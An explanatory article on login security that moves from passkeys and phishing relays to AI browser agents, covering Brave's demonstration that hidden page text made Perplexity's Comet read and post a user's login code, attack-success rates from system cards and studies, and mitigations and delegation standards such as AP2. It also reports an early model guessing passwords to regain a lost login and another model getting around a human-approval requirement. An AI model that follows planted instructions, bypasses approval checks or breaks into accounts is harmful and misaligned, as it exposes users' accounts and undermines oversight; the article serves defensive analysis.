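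NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres, which could include the building next door. This proximity check is much cruder than distance bounding, and an accomplice close to Nora could in principle pick up the signal and forward it. But an attacker who needs an accomplice near each victim can't defraud thousands of people remotely. NIST also lets two devices that have connected before reuse stored connection details, so the proximity check may apply only the first time.

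### PoisonSeed and its correction

In July 2025, criminals appeared to have beaten this system. Nahorney and Overstreet (2025), in *PoisonSeed bypassing FIDO keys to ‘fetch’ user accounts*, described a phishing attack on a customer of their company, Expel, which monitors other companies' systems for break-ins. (FIDO is the family of login standards that includes passkeys, and PoisonSeed is a phishing campaign aimed at cryptocurrency wallets.) They wrote that the attacker had relayed a QR code to the victim, who scanned it and so let the attacker in.

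Yubico disputed this, telling SC Media that the research didn't show a flaw in passkeys. Yubico makes security keys, so it had an interest in the matter, but Expel withdrew the claim eight days after making it.

Expel's *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025) reports that, according to the login records, the attacker passed the password check with a stolen username and password. Every later check failed, and the attacker never reached the account's protected resources. The victim received a QR code, but a correctly built system won't complete the login unless the phone is near the computer that displayed the code.

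So the attacker relayed the password but got nothing usable from the passkey. One incident can't show that every product performs the Bluetooth check properly, but this one illustrates how easily investigators can mistake an attempted relay for a successful one if they see the QR code and the password login but don't check how the later steps ended.

### When the site accepts something weaker

A bank that offers passkeys usually keeps another login method for people who lose their phones. An attacker can try to get Nora to use that method instead. In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021) examined how attackers can persuade users to switch to a weaker method.

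In August 2025, Proofpoint researchers changed a phishing relay so that Microsoft's login system would not offer the passkey, and the test user had to choose another method. The relay then captured the session as usual. The attack works only if the account has another login method, but Proofpoint notes that most administrators keep one for account recovery.

Nobody used the passkey in this test, so the cryptography didn't fail. At the time, Proofpoint had seen no criminals using this method and thought they had easier targets. But by September 2026, IntelFusions was reporting that the BigBear 2.0 phishing service could switch off security keys to reach a weaker login.

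Because the attacker chooses which login method to attack, Nora could use a passkey 99 times out of 100 and still lose her account by entering a texted code on a fake page once. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* goes further and argues that a passkey adds effectively no security if the site still accepts a password alone.

If Nora always uses a passkey, she may be suspicious when a page suddenly asks for a password, and she won't type one into the wrong site. But both benefits depend on her habits, so the site can't guarantee them. Netcraft has also found phishing pages that mention passkeys, sometimes because the criminals copied the real page. Nora might press the passkey button on such a page, assume the site has a fault when it fails, and try her password instead.

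To get the full benefit of passkeys, a site has to stop accepting weaker methods for the same access. It could still accept a texted code for something harmless, such as viewing branch opening hours in a customer's preferred language, but not for transferring money. Netcraft expects sites that use passkeys this way to remain uncommon for some time.

### "Your passkey needs updating"

Criminals also exploit people's unfamiliarity with passkeys. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a series of break-ins that had been going on since May. The break-ins often began with a call or message to an employee's personal phone, supposedly from the company's IT help desk. The attacker said that the employee's passkey or login settings needed an urgent update and sent a link to a fake page.

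Attackers often used passkey setup only as a pretext. In some cases, the page relayed the employee's password and a weaker form of MFA. In others, the employee approved a device code on Microsoft's genuine site. In Microsoft's timeline of one relay, the attacker completed MFA a minute after the first login attempt and opened the company's list of applications a minute later.

As with Tycoon 2FA, the attackers then added their own phone number or authenticator app to the account. In one log that Microsoft published, a second authenticator appears about three minutes after the employee's own app was last used. In another attack, an authenticator that the attacker had apparently added days earlier supplied the code for a new login.

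In these cases, the attackers used weaker logins and then exploited enrolment, the process for adding a new login method. None of them forged or relayed a passkey signature. Enrolment needs at least as much protection as login, because an attacker who can add a method no longer has to defeat the existing ones. Microsoft recommends requiring phishing-resistant MFA before anyone can change their login methods, and checking a person's identity carefully before the help desk resets anything.

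A new employee doesn't have a passkey to use for this first step. In one of W3C's examples, the employer posts a security key that already contains a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief would have to intercept both. This is slower than sending a link, but there's no link for a criminal to imitate.

Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* had described similar phone calls in July. Since May, administrators had been able to make Microsoft's login system remind employees to set up passkeys, and some reminders were on by default, so an employee might have been expecting such a request. Okta hadn't seen these callers break into Microsoft accounts directly, but it was poorly placed to see successful attacks on other companies, because the phishing kit couldn't handle companies that log in through an outside provider such as Okta.

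### Binding the session to the laptop

A passkey protects the login, but the bank then gives Nora's browser a session token. Malware on her laptop can copy the token and send it to an attacker, who then doesn't need the passkey. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that the malware can take tokens already in the browser or wait for her to log in to more accounts.

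Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) are Google's defense against this theft. When Nora logs in, her browser creates another pair of keys for that session. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* explains that Chrome on Windows protects these keys with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer. The site can repeatedly request proof that the browser still has the private key, and an attacker with only the cookie can't provide it.

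DBSC doesn't replace passkeys, because in a live relay it would bind the session to the attacker's machine. A passkey stops that relay but doesn't protect against a cookie stolen later. With both, an attacker generally has to work from Nora's computer to use her session. Malware can do that, so an infected laptop still isn't safe, but the attacker can no longer just sell the cookie to someone else.

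Deployment was still limited in 2026. In April, Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome on Windows and said a macOS version would follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Google Workspace, its email and office software. Other websites have to add support themselves, so a suitable browser alone doesn't protect all of Nora's accounts.

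Microsoft has a similar feature called Token Protection. As of November, it covered only programs installed on the computer, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Phishing and fiction* (2026), a sponsored article by the security company dotSec. An employee using Outlook in a browser would therefore not have had this protection.

### How many people use passkeys?

WebAuthn became a web standard in March 2019, but passkeys became widespread only later. In late 2024, Google said 800 million of its accounts used them, and Amazon said more than 175 million of its customers had set one up. These figures are two years old, and they don't show how many of the accounts would still accept a password or a texted code. They are therefore better evidence that people can use passkeys than that phishing no longer works on those accounts.

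On 1 September 2026, Microsoft began making passkeys the default in Entra, the system many employers use for staff logins. People who had been receiving codes by text or phone call would be prompted to register a passkey the next time they completed a multi-factor authentication check. Microsoft told customers they could also use other phishing-resistant methods, contrary to ITPro's report that Entra would operate "solely with passkeys".

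On 1 February 2027, Microsoft will stop delivering texted and spoken codes itself. Pomaranski explains in *Can passkeys be phished?* that organisations can temporarily delay the passkey rollout but not this change. Those that still need such codes will have to arrange their own telecom provider, so some employees will probably keep getting texted codes after February.

### Lost phones and shared accounts

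The most common worry about passkeys is losing the device that holds them. A password manager can sync Nora's passkeys to her other devices, so she still has them on her laptop if she loses her phone. But the security of her bank account then depends partly on her password manager account. If a criminal can recover that account with a texted code, he may be able to get her passkeys without attacking the bank.

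A passkey that can't leave its device avoids this problem, but Nora loses the passkey if she loses the device. WebAuthn's signed data includes flags that show whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it has been. A bank could use these flags to notice that Nora has only one copy of her passkey and ask her to register a second key before she needs it.

As a rough example, suppose a bank has a million customers and 2% lose a device each year. With one unsynced passkey each, 20,000 people a year would need account recovery, or about 55 a day. If everyone had passkeys on two devices and the losses were independent, only 400 a year would lose both. The real number would be higher, since one burglary or house fire can take both devices, but with fewer recoveries the bank could still check each person much more carefully.

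A customer without a working passkey needs another way into the account, and an impostor will try to use it. Quick recovery by email or text helps honest customers but brings back the weakness that passkeys removed. A visit to a branch with identity documents is harder to relay, but some customers live far from a branch or can't travel. As a compromise, the bank could restore access quickly but delay large payments for a few days and warn the customer through every contact method it already had.

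Being without a phone temporarily is also a problem, and many people in Google's 2019 experiment didn't have theirs with them. Synced passkeys help people who are using another of their own devices, but Nora would still have trouble at a library if she had left her phone at home.

Sharing an account also takes more planning. Nora can tell her husband the password for their electricity account over the phone, but she can't read him a passkey. Ideally, the company lets each of them register a separate one, so that either can lose a device or leave the household without affecting the other's access. Some password managers let people share passkeys, though access may then be hard to take back. If the couple share a tablet and both can unlock it, the company may not be able to tell which of them signed in.

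## Perplexity's Comet: a user's own agent hands over a one-time code

A passkey stops a fake site from logging in as Nora, but it doesn't restrict software already working inside her accounts, such as a browser agent. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that an attacker could use the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, against its own user.

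In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who asked Comet to summarise a web page where an attacker had hidden instructions for the assistant. The assistant followed them, requesting a login code for the user's Perplexity account, reading the code in the user's open mailbox, and posting it with the user's email address where the attacker could see both.

The address and the code were enough to take over the account. This was a demonstration, and Brave reported no real thefts. Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the problem within two days.

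### A fix that didn't hold

Perplexity released its first fix on 27 July 2025, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. The vulnerability appeared to be fixed on 13 August, so Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and added a note about this.

PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both companies could be partly right if Perplexity blocked the demonstrated attack but not every variation on it. About two months later, Brave got Comet to follow instructions hidden in a screenshot, in text Willison describes as imperceptible to the human eye.

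Trail of Bits, a security firm that Perplexity hired to test Comet before launch, found a closely related weakness in April 2025 and warned the company. Its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes four techniques that could each send the contents of a user's Gmail account to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of a page. The auditors took emails, not login codes, but an attacker who can read a mailbox can also read any codes in it.

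Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Some gaps must have remained, since Brave got into a mailbox by a similar route three months after the audit. One fake warning written by the auditors fooled the assistant while it contained their accidental typing errors, but the assistant identified it as fraudulent once they corrected the spelling. If typing errors can decide whether an attack works, blocking the attacks that testers find won't give much assurance about the rest.

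The software developer Simon Willison expects that nobody can build a safe browser agent of Comet's type. In *Agentic Browser Security*, his commentary on Brave's findings, Willison (2025) explains that a language model receives the user's request and the text of the page as one stream. Brave had recommended separating the two clearly. Willison replied, "If only it were that easy!", because nobody had yet shown a reliable way to make a model keep them apart.

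### Two channels, one agent

The other relays of one-time codes worked only if a person gave up the code. Nora had to type it into Tycoon 2FA's fake page or read it out to ATHR's voice agent. In the Comet demonstration, the user only asked for a summary. She never saw a request for the code, so suspicion of such requests would not have helped her.

The attack worked because the assistant could both operate the browser and read the mailbox. A bank that emails Nora a code is relying on her mailbox being separate from the browser that is trying to log in. If one agent controls both, whoever controls the agent can start a login and collect the answer. (Email is a weak second channel anyway, and NIST doesn't accept it for out-of-band checks.)

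A simple calculation shows how much this separation can be worth. Suppose Nora's browser and her mailbox each have a 1 in 100 chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year. The chance that both do is

P(both) = P(browser) × P(mailbox, if the attacker already has the browser)

If two checks each fail 1 time in 100 and are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one agent holds both, the second fails whenever the first does, so both fail together 1 time in 100, and the second check adds no protection.

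Real channels are rarely independent, even without an agent. Malware on Nora's laptop could take her saved passwords and read her email at the same time. If 20% of the attackers who got into her browser could also get into her mailbox, both channels would fail 1 time in 500. A phishing relay is even more effective, because Nora has access to both channels and can pass on everything the attacker needs in one visit. The figure of 1 in 10,000 was already too optimistic for a customer who can be deceived.

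The 1 in 100 figure for the agent is also uncertain. An agent that reads hundreds of unfamiliar pages a week encounters more hostile text than one that only fills in expense forms. But an agent that begins to follow a planted instruction may stop before it has opened the mailbox, found the code and sent it.

A code texted to Nora's phone is harder for the agent to reach, unless she also receives her texts on the computer. A code from an authenticator app on the phone is also harder to reach. Neither protects an account already open in the browser, because the agent doesn't need to log in to it.

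### How often agents follow planted instructions

Browser agents have become much harder to mislead since 2025, but the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The most detailed figures come from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of 129 browser tasks, each containing an attack written by professional testers, with ten attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Claude Opus 5. In a similar test of 110 tasks in September, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 2.64%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

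OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. The benchmark covers coding, using other software tools and operating a computer screen. An attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

In independent and academic tests, the share of attacks that succeed ranges from none to nearly all. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attacks on two slightly older models during multi-step web tasks, and none of the 140 attempts worked.

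In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took hidden instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites and first replayed them unchanged in a closed test environment. (Several of the researchers work at Perplexity.) If an attack failed, other AI models examined what the agent had done and rewrote the instructions, for up to 64 attempts in total.

| Test | Attack | Target | Success |
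|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Professional testers' attacks in a browser | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% of attempts; none with full safeguards |
| Anthropic, September | Attacks developed against an older Claude model, in a browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts; none with full safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, September | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% overall, 4.1% when operating a screen |
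| Saban, June | Hand-written attacks on web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 |
| Chen and colleagues, October | Real instructions, unchanged | Seven models | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, October | The same, rewritten after each failure | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.66% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, October | The same, rewritten after each failure | GPT-5.5 | 65.23% of tasks |
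| Chen and colleagues, October | The same, rewritten after each failure | Five other models | 78.81–95.41% of tasks |

Claude Sonnet 5's results depended heavily on the test method. It was the most resistant model in both Anthropic's September browser test and the rewriting test. Only 0.28% of attempts succeeded in the browser test, but in the rewriting test, where the attacker could watch the agent fail and try again from the same starting point, the attacker eventually succeeded on nearly a third of tasks. Someone who posts hidden text on a public page doesn't normally get such detailed feedback from a stranger's agent. But an attacker could practise on the same product at home, so the lower figures understate the risk from a determined attack.

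An attack's success also depended on its goal. Rewritten attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer to the user, but on 7.9% when they had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. Stealing a login code takes several actions, so it probably belongs with the harder goals. The headline rates don't separate login codes from other kinds of private data.

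Over ten attempts per task, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at least once on 10 of the 110 tasks, or 9%. If each attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success, that figure would be about 23%. It was lower because attacks succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and never on most. Twenty-one of the 29 successes came when the product had passed the request to an older model, which it does if a filter flags the request as too risky for the main one.

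A score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Saban calculates that 0 successes in 140 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%. The same calculation for Anthropic's 110 tasks gives an upper limit of about 3.3%. Scores can also get worse when the attacks improve. Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added 670 new attacks, though the test settings also changed.

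Saban also found that models that resisted every browser attack were vulnerable to planted instructions in a coding test, where some attacks worked up to 100% of the time. He concludes that developers have trained their models mainly against the attacks researchers try most often. A good browser score may therefore be a poor guide to how safe the same agent is when it opens a spreadsheet or an unfamiliar program.

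The test closest to Nora's mailbox was on OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that handle email and other work. OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails among ordinary ones, and none led to an unauthorised action. In a second test, software revised each email after it failed, but none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. Human testers found some weaknesses in how the agents disclosed sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the agents' rules in response and says the remaining attacks usually need a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

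### Asking before a sensitive step

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that an agent ask the user before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email. Perplexity was using such confirmations by December 2025, according to the security company Evoke Security (2025). In the Comet demonstration, asking the user to approve a public post containing a login code would have given them a chance to stop it.

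OpenAI has measured the effect of giving its models a rule about when to ask the user. The tests used workplace tasks with unclear instructions and confusing permissions, so the results include ordinary mistakes as well as data leaks. The table shows how often each model did something the user wouldn't have wanted.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rule | GPT-5.6 Sol, with rule | GPT-6 Astra, no rule | GPT-6 Astra, with rule |
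|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rule made a large difference to the older model, especially for payments. Astra already behaved more carefully, so the rule had less to prevent, and it didn't reduce data leaks at all. That may be because a purchase has an obvious moment to stop and ask, whereas private data can leave in an ordinary-looking message or web request.

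The rule in these tests was an instruction to the model, and a model can misapply or ignore instructions. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to get around a requirement for human approval. It would be safer for the browser itself to block the step until the user approves it.

Even then, the user has to read the request. If Nora properly checks nine requests out of ten, confirmation will stop about 90% of the harmful ones, but if the agent asks so often that she checks only one in ten, that falls to about 10%. Nobody seems to have published data on how often people approve a browser agent's requests without reading them, but people have a record of approving login prompts carelessly and may do the same here.

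Limiting how often the agent asks for approval should help, as long as it asks about the right things. Each request should also show what will happen, as a payment app shows the amount and the payee. Nora learns almost nothing from "Allow Comet to continue?", but "Post your login code on a public page?" would alarm most people.

### Logging in without the agent

An agent can also stop at the login page and hand control of the browser to the user. Nora types her password and code herself, and the agent resumes when she has finished. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, worked this way and took no screenshots while the user was typing.

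This keeps the password and the code away from the model, and it makes an unexpected login visible. If Nora had asked for a summary of a web page, a sudden login prompt would have given her good reason to be suspicious. But the handover has to be compulsory. Anthropic's monitoring caught an early version of Opus 5 that lost its login during a test and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Comet's refusal to fill in login forms in the CAPTCHA tests suggests its assistant has become more cautious.

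Having the agent hand over to her at every login is tedious if Nora wants it to work while she sleeps. A password manager can fill in the password instead, without showing it to the model. When the agent reports that it has reached a login page, the password manager checks the site's address and enters the password directly into the page. Hostile text can't make the model repeat a password it has never received. The address check also protects against look-alike sites, much as it does with a passkey.

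The same method works for codes that the password manager generates, but not for codes sent to a mailbox the agent can read. Neither method limits what the agent does in Nora's account after login. The published attack rates don't isolate the effect of either method, so both seem like sensible precautions that still need testing.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

Many agents use a second program to check whatever the agent reads for planted instructions. This can help even if the second program is no more capable than the agent. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model identified it as an attack in a separate test. The models could often detect these attacks but missed or disregarded them while working on something else.

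False alarms limit how strict such a filter can be. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to judge web pages, it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. A small model they had trained to do this flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in their original web format, but up to 7.4% in the simplified formats that some agents use. For an agent that reads 200 harmless pages a day, 14% would mean about 28 false alarms and 1.35% about three. The harmless pages were copies of attacked ones with the attack removed, so the rates on ordinary pages could differ.

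Anthropic's strongest setting combines a filter on incoming text with one that checks the agent's actions before they happen. In July the company said the two "fail independently", because one acts on what comes in and the other on what goes out. This is the same assumption as with Nora's browser and mailbox. If each filter misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Filtering at different points makes shared misses less likely, but an instruction that sounds like part of the user's task could still get past both. No attack succeeded in Anthropic's tests of the combination, which is good evidence that it works against those attacks but doesn't show that the filters fail independently.

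*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that filters make this type of attack less likely but don't eliminate it, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank. That is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people, who give away codes fairly often. But one hidden comment can reach every agent that reads the page without extra work by the attacker. If 1,000 agents read it and 0.49% follow it, the lowest rate that Chen and colleagues found for unmodified attacks, the attack succeeds against about five of them.

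Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has said some of these attacks will probably persist. Willison prefers a design called CaMeL, in which the system plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. The plan for summarising a page wouldn't include opening a mailbox, so text on the page couldn't add that step. The drawback is that many useful tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way.

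### Keeping the agent out of the mailbox

The simplest protection against the Comet attack is not to let the agent read email. Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Chaikin and Sahib question why a browser should be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and they suggest keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing so that nobody starts the agent by accident in a window where they are logged in to many accounts.

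Nora can do something similar by running the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to her email. A planted instruction could still mislead the agent, but it couldn't open her mailbox. This protection is more reliable than the others against this threat because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack or Nora reading a warning. The evidence for it is mostly this reasoning, since the published tests measure whether agents follow instructions, not how much damage a restricted agent could do.

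The restriction also makes an agent less useful, since one that can't read email can't find a flight confirmation or answer a customer. An email service could instead let the agent read everything except messages that contain login codes or password resets. This filter would miss some codes in unusual formats and sometimes hide a harmless message that Nora needs. Services that expect customers to use agents could also stop emailing codes, or give the agent a limited login of its own so that it never needs Nora's.

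## Agents with their own credentials: delegation instead of borrowed codes

If Nora doesn't give her AI agent access to her mailbox, she has to help it log in. Suppose she asks it to pay her electricity bill. It opens the bank's site on a rented server, types her password, and asks her for the code the bank has just texted her. She reads it out, the agent types it in, and the bank opens a session.

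To the bank, this looks much like a login through Tycoon 2FA. In both cases, the right password and code come from a computer that isn't Nora's. She agreed to this login and knew nothing about the Tycoon 2FA one, but nothing sent to the bank shows what she agreed to.

The bank can see that a login comes from a rented server, but blocking all such logins would also turn away honest customers who use assistants.

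Giving a code to an honest assistant also does some harm. Banks tell customers never to give anyone a code, and a customer who reads one to her assistant every week may find it less strange when ATHR's voice agent asks for one. The assistant also gets a session in which it can do almost anything Nora can, although it only needed to pay one bill.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, described the same gap in April when it announced work on standards for agents. Users may have to share their credentials, and services cannot reliably verify who authorised an action, under what conditions and within what limits.

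### Permission without the password

OAuth, the family of standards used for television logins, already fills part of this gap. To let an assistant read her calendar, Nora logs in on the calendar service's own page, which names the assistant and lists the access it is requesting. If she agrees, the service gives the assistant an access token for reading the calendar. The assistant never handles her password or a code, and she can cancel its access without changing her password.

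A 2020 extension called token exchange lets a token identify both Nora and the assistant, so the service can see that the assistant is acting for her. The standard calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, where the service can't tell the assistant from Nora. An assistant that types in Nora's code is impersonating her in this sense, even though it has her permission.

OAuth permissions are often too broad for shopping. Many are short labels, such as "payments", that don't specify an amount or shop. A 2023 extension allows those details, but each service has to support it. Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it, as with a session cookie.

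### A pair of shoes for under $200

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign those details. It launched in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy something while its user is away.

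The worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers with a price limit of $200. Suppose Nora wants them but will be in a meeting when they go on sale. Her agent first writes down what it thinks she wants in two documents called mandates:

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | One pair of these sneakers from one named shop | Up to $200 to that shop, for an order under the linked checkout mandate |
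| Who checks it | The shop | Nora's payment provider and, where involved, the card network |
| How long it lasts | One hour | One hour |

Both mandates contain the agent's public key. The agent keeps the matching private key, which it will need later.

Nora approves the mandates on a "trusted surface" rather than in her chat with the agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The screen shows her the terms and asks her to confirm, for example with a fingerprint.

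At this point, AP2 lets Nora sign the mandates with a digital-wallet key backed by an issuer that the shop trusts. Or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after Nora agrees on its screen. The published example appears to use a company's key, labelled "agent-provider-key-1", so the shop has to trust that company to have asked her properly.

The agent can now shop alone. When it finds the sneakers for $199, the purchase goes like this:

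1. The shop signs a description of the order, including the item and the total.
2. The agent calculates a hash of the signed order. It puts the hash in two final mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and signs both with its private key.
3. The payment provider checks the final payment mandate against the one Nora approved, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
4. The shop checks that the hash matches its latest version of the order and that the order fits the checkout mandate Nora approved.
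5. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and sends the payment for authorisation. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The payment provider's decision mostly comes down to a few comparisons:

amount ≤ $200, payee ∈ {shops Nora approved}, time ≤ expiry

It also verifies the signatures and checks that the agent's key is the one in Nora's mandate. This resembles dynamic linking, except that Nora approves a maximum price and a list of shops before the agent finds a particular order.

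### When something misleads the agent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The required checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the shop or payment provider uses a language model for other things. Suppose hidden text on a web page takes control of Nora's agent after she has approved the mandates:

| What the agent tries | What should happen |
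|---|---|
| Buy a $900 watch from the approved shop | The shop refuses the item and the payment provider refuses the amount |
| Pay $150 to another shop | The payment provider refuses the payee |
| Send copies of the mandates to an attacker | The attacker can't use them without the agent's private key |
| Buy the sneakers for $199 when waiting would have saved $50 | The purchase goes through |
| Buy the sneakers twice | It depends on who is counting |

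The last row is a weak point. The specification forbids an agent to use a mandate again unless the first attempt failed, but a malicious agent could ignore that rule. Payment providers may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to. The most Nora could lose is therefore

maximum loss = $200 × number of purchases accepted

If the provider accepts only one, her loss can't exceed $200. The agent's developer can also reduce the risk by keeping the private key in separate software that checks each purchase before signing and that the language model can't override.

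The documentation also appears to mix units for the price limit. It defines the limit in cents, and the sneaker example correctly uses 20000, but another example shows 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that confused the two could turn Nora's $200 limit into $20,000. Mistakes like this are normal in version 0.2, but someone needs to fix this one before the system handles real payments.

The public samples use mock payment companies, so they show how the design should work and provide no evidence about fraud in real use.

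### Signing the visit as well as the purchase

An agent can identify itself to the sites it visits using Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare helped develop. The agent's developer publishes a public key and the agent signs its web requests, so a site can check which company's agent is visiting. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature doesn't show which user sent the agent or what that user allowed it to do.

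Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method. A shop can use it to check that Visa recognises the agent and whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. It can also carry information about the customer. The signature covers the shop's address and expires quickly, so another site can't reuse it.

These schemes are at very different stages:

| Scheme | Who is behind it | What a site learns | Status |
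|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | IETF | What a user has allowed an application to do | Widely used, but proposals specifically for agents are drafts |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare and others, through an IETF working group | Which company's agent sent a request | In use by some agents, though its IETF documents were still drafts in early 2026 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Whether Visa recognises the agent and what it is trying to do | Published in October 2025, with early adopters |
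| AP2 | Google, now through the FIDO Alliance | What the user agreed to buy and pay | Version 0.2, with public samples |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | What the user authorised | Contributed to the FIDO Alliance as a starting point |

Several IETF drafts propose ways for OAuth to represent an agent acting for a user. Anyone can submit a draft, so these don't necessarily have the IETF's support. NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for a proposed project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access.

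The FIDO Alliance has two groups working on this, one on agent logins, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and one on payments, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups' specifications as still in development. Having competitors in the same group makes a common standard more likely, though they all have something to gain from its design. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that donating the protocol also helps Google stay deeply involved in agent payments.

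### Can a shop turn an agent away?

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

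In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*), so in her view Nora's consent wasn't enough.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. It held that Comet's assistant is a tool, and that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The way the assistant works mattered a lot to the ruling. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). On the evidence before the court, only the user's own browser contacted Amazon.

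A court might therefore take a different view of an agent on a rented server, such as the one that paid Nora's electricity bill. According to a report on Stockopedia, one of the judges, Eric Tung, had suggested at the June hearing that even with Comet "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to access websites. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court kept it narrow, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn won that way against the data company hiQ. Ropes & Gray describe how hiQ won an earlier ruling under the same anti-hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages.

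Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The case then returned to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse. The appeals court had relied heavily on how Perplexity's servers work, so the accusation could change the outcome if Amazon proves it.

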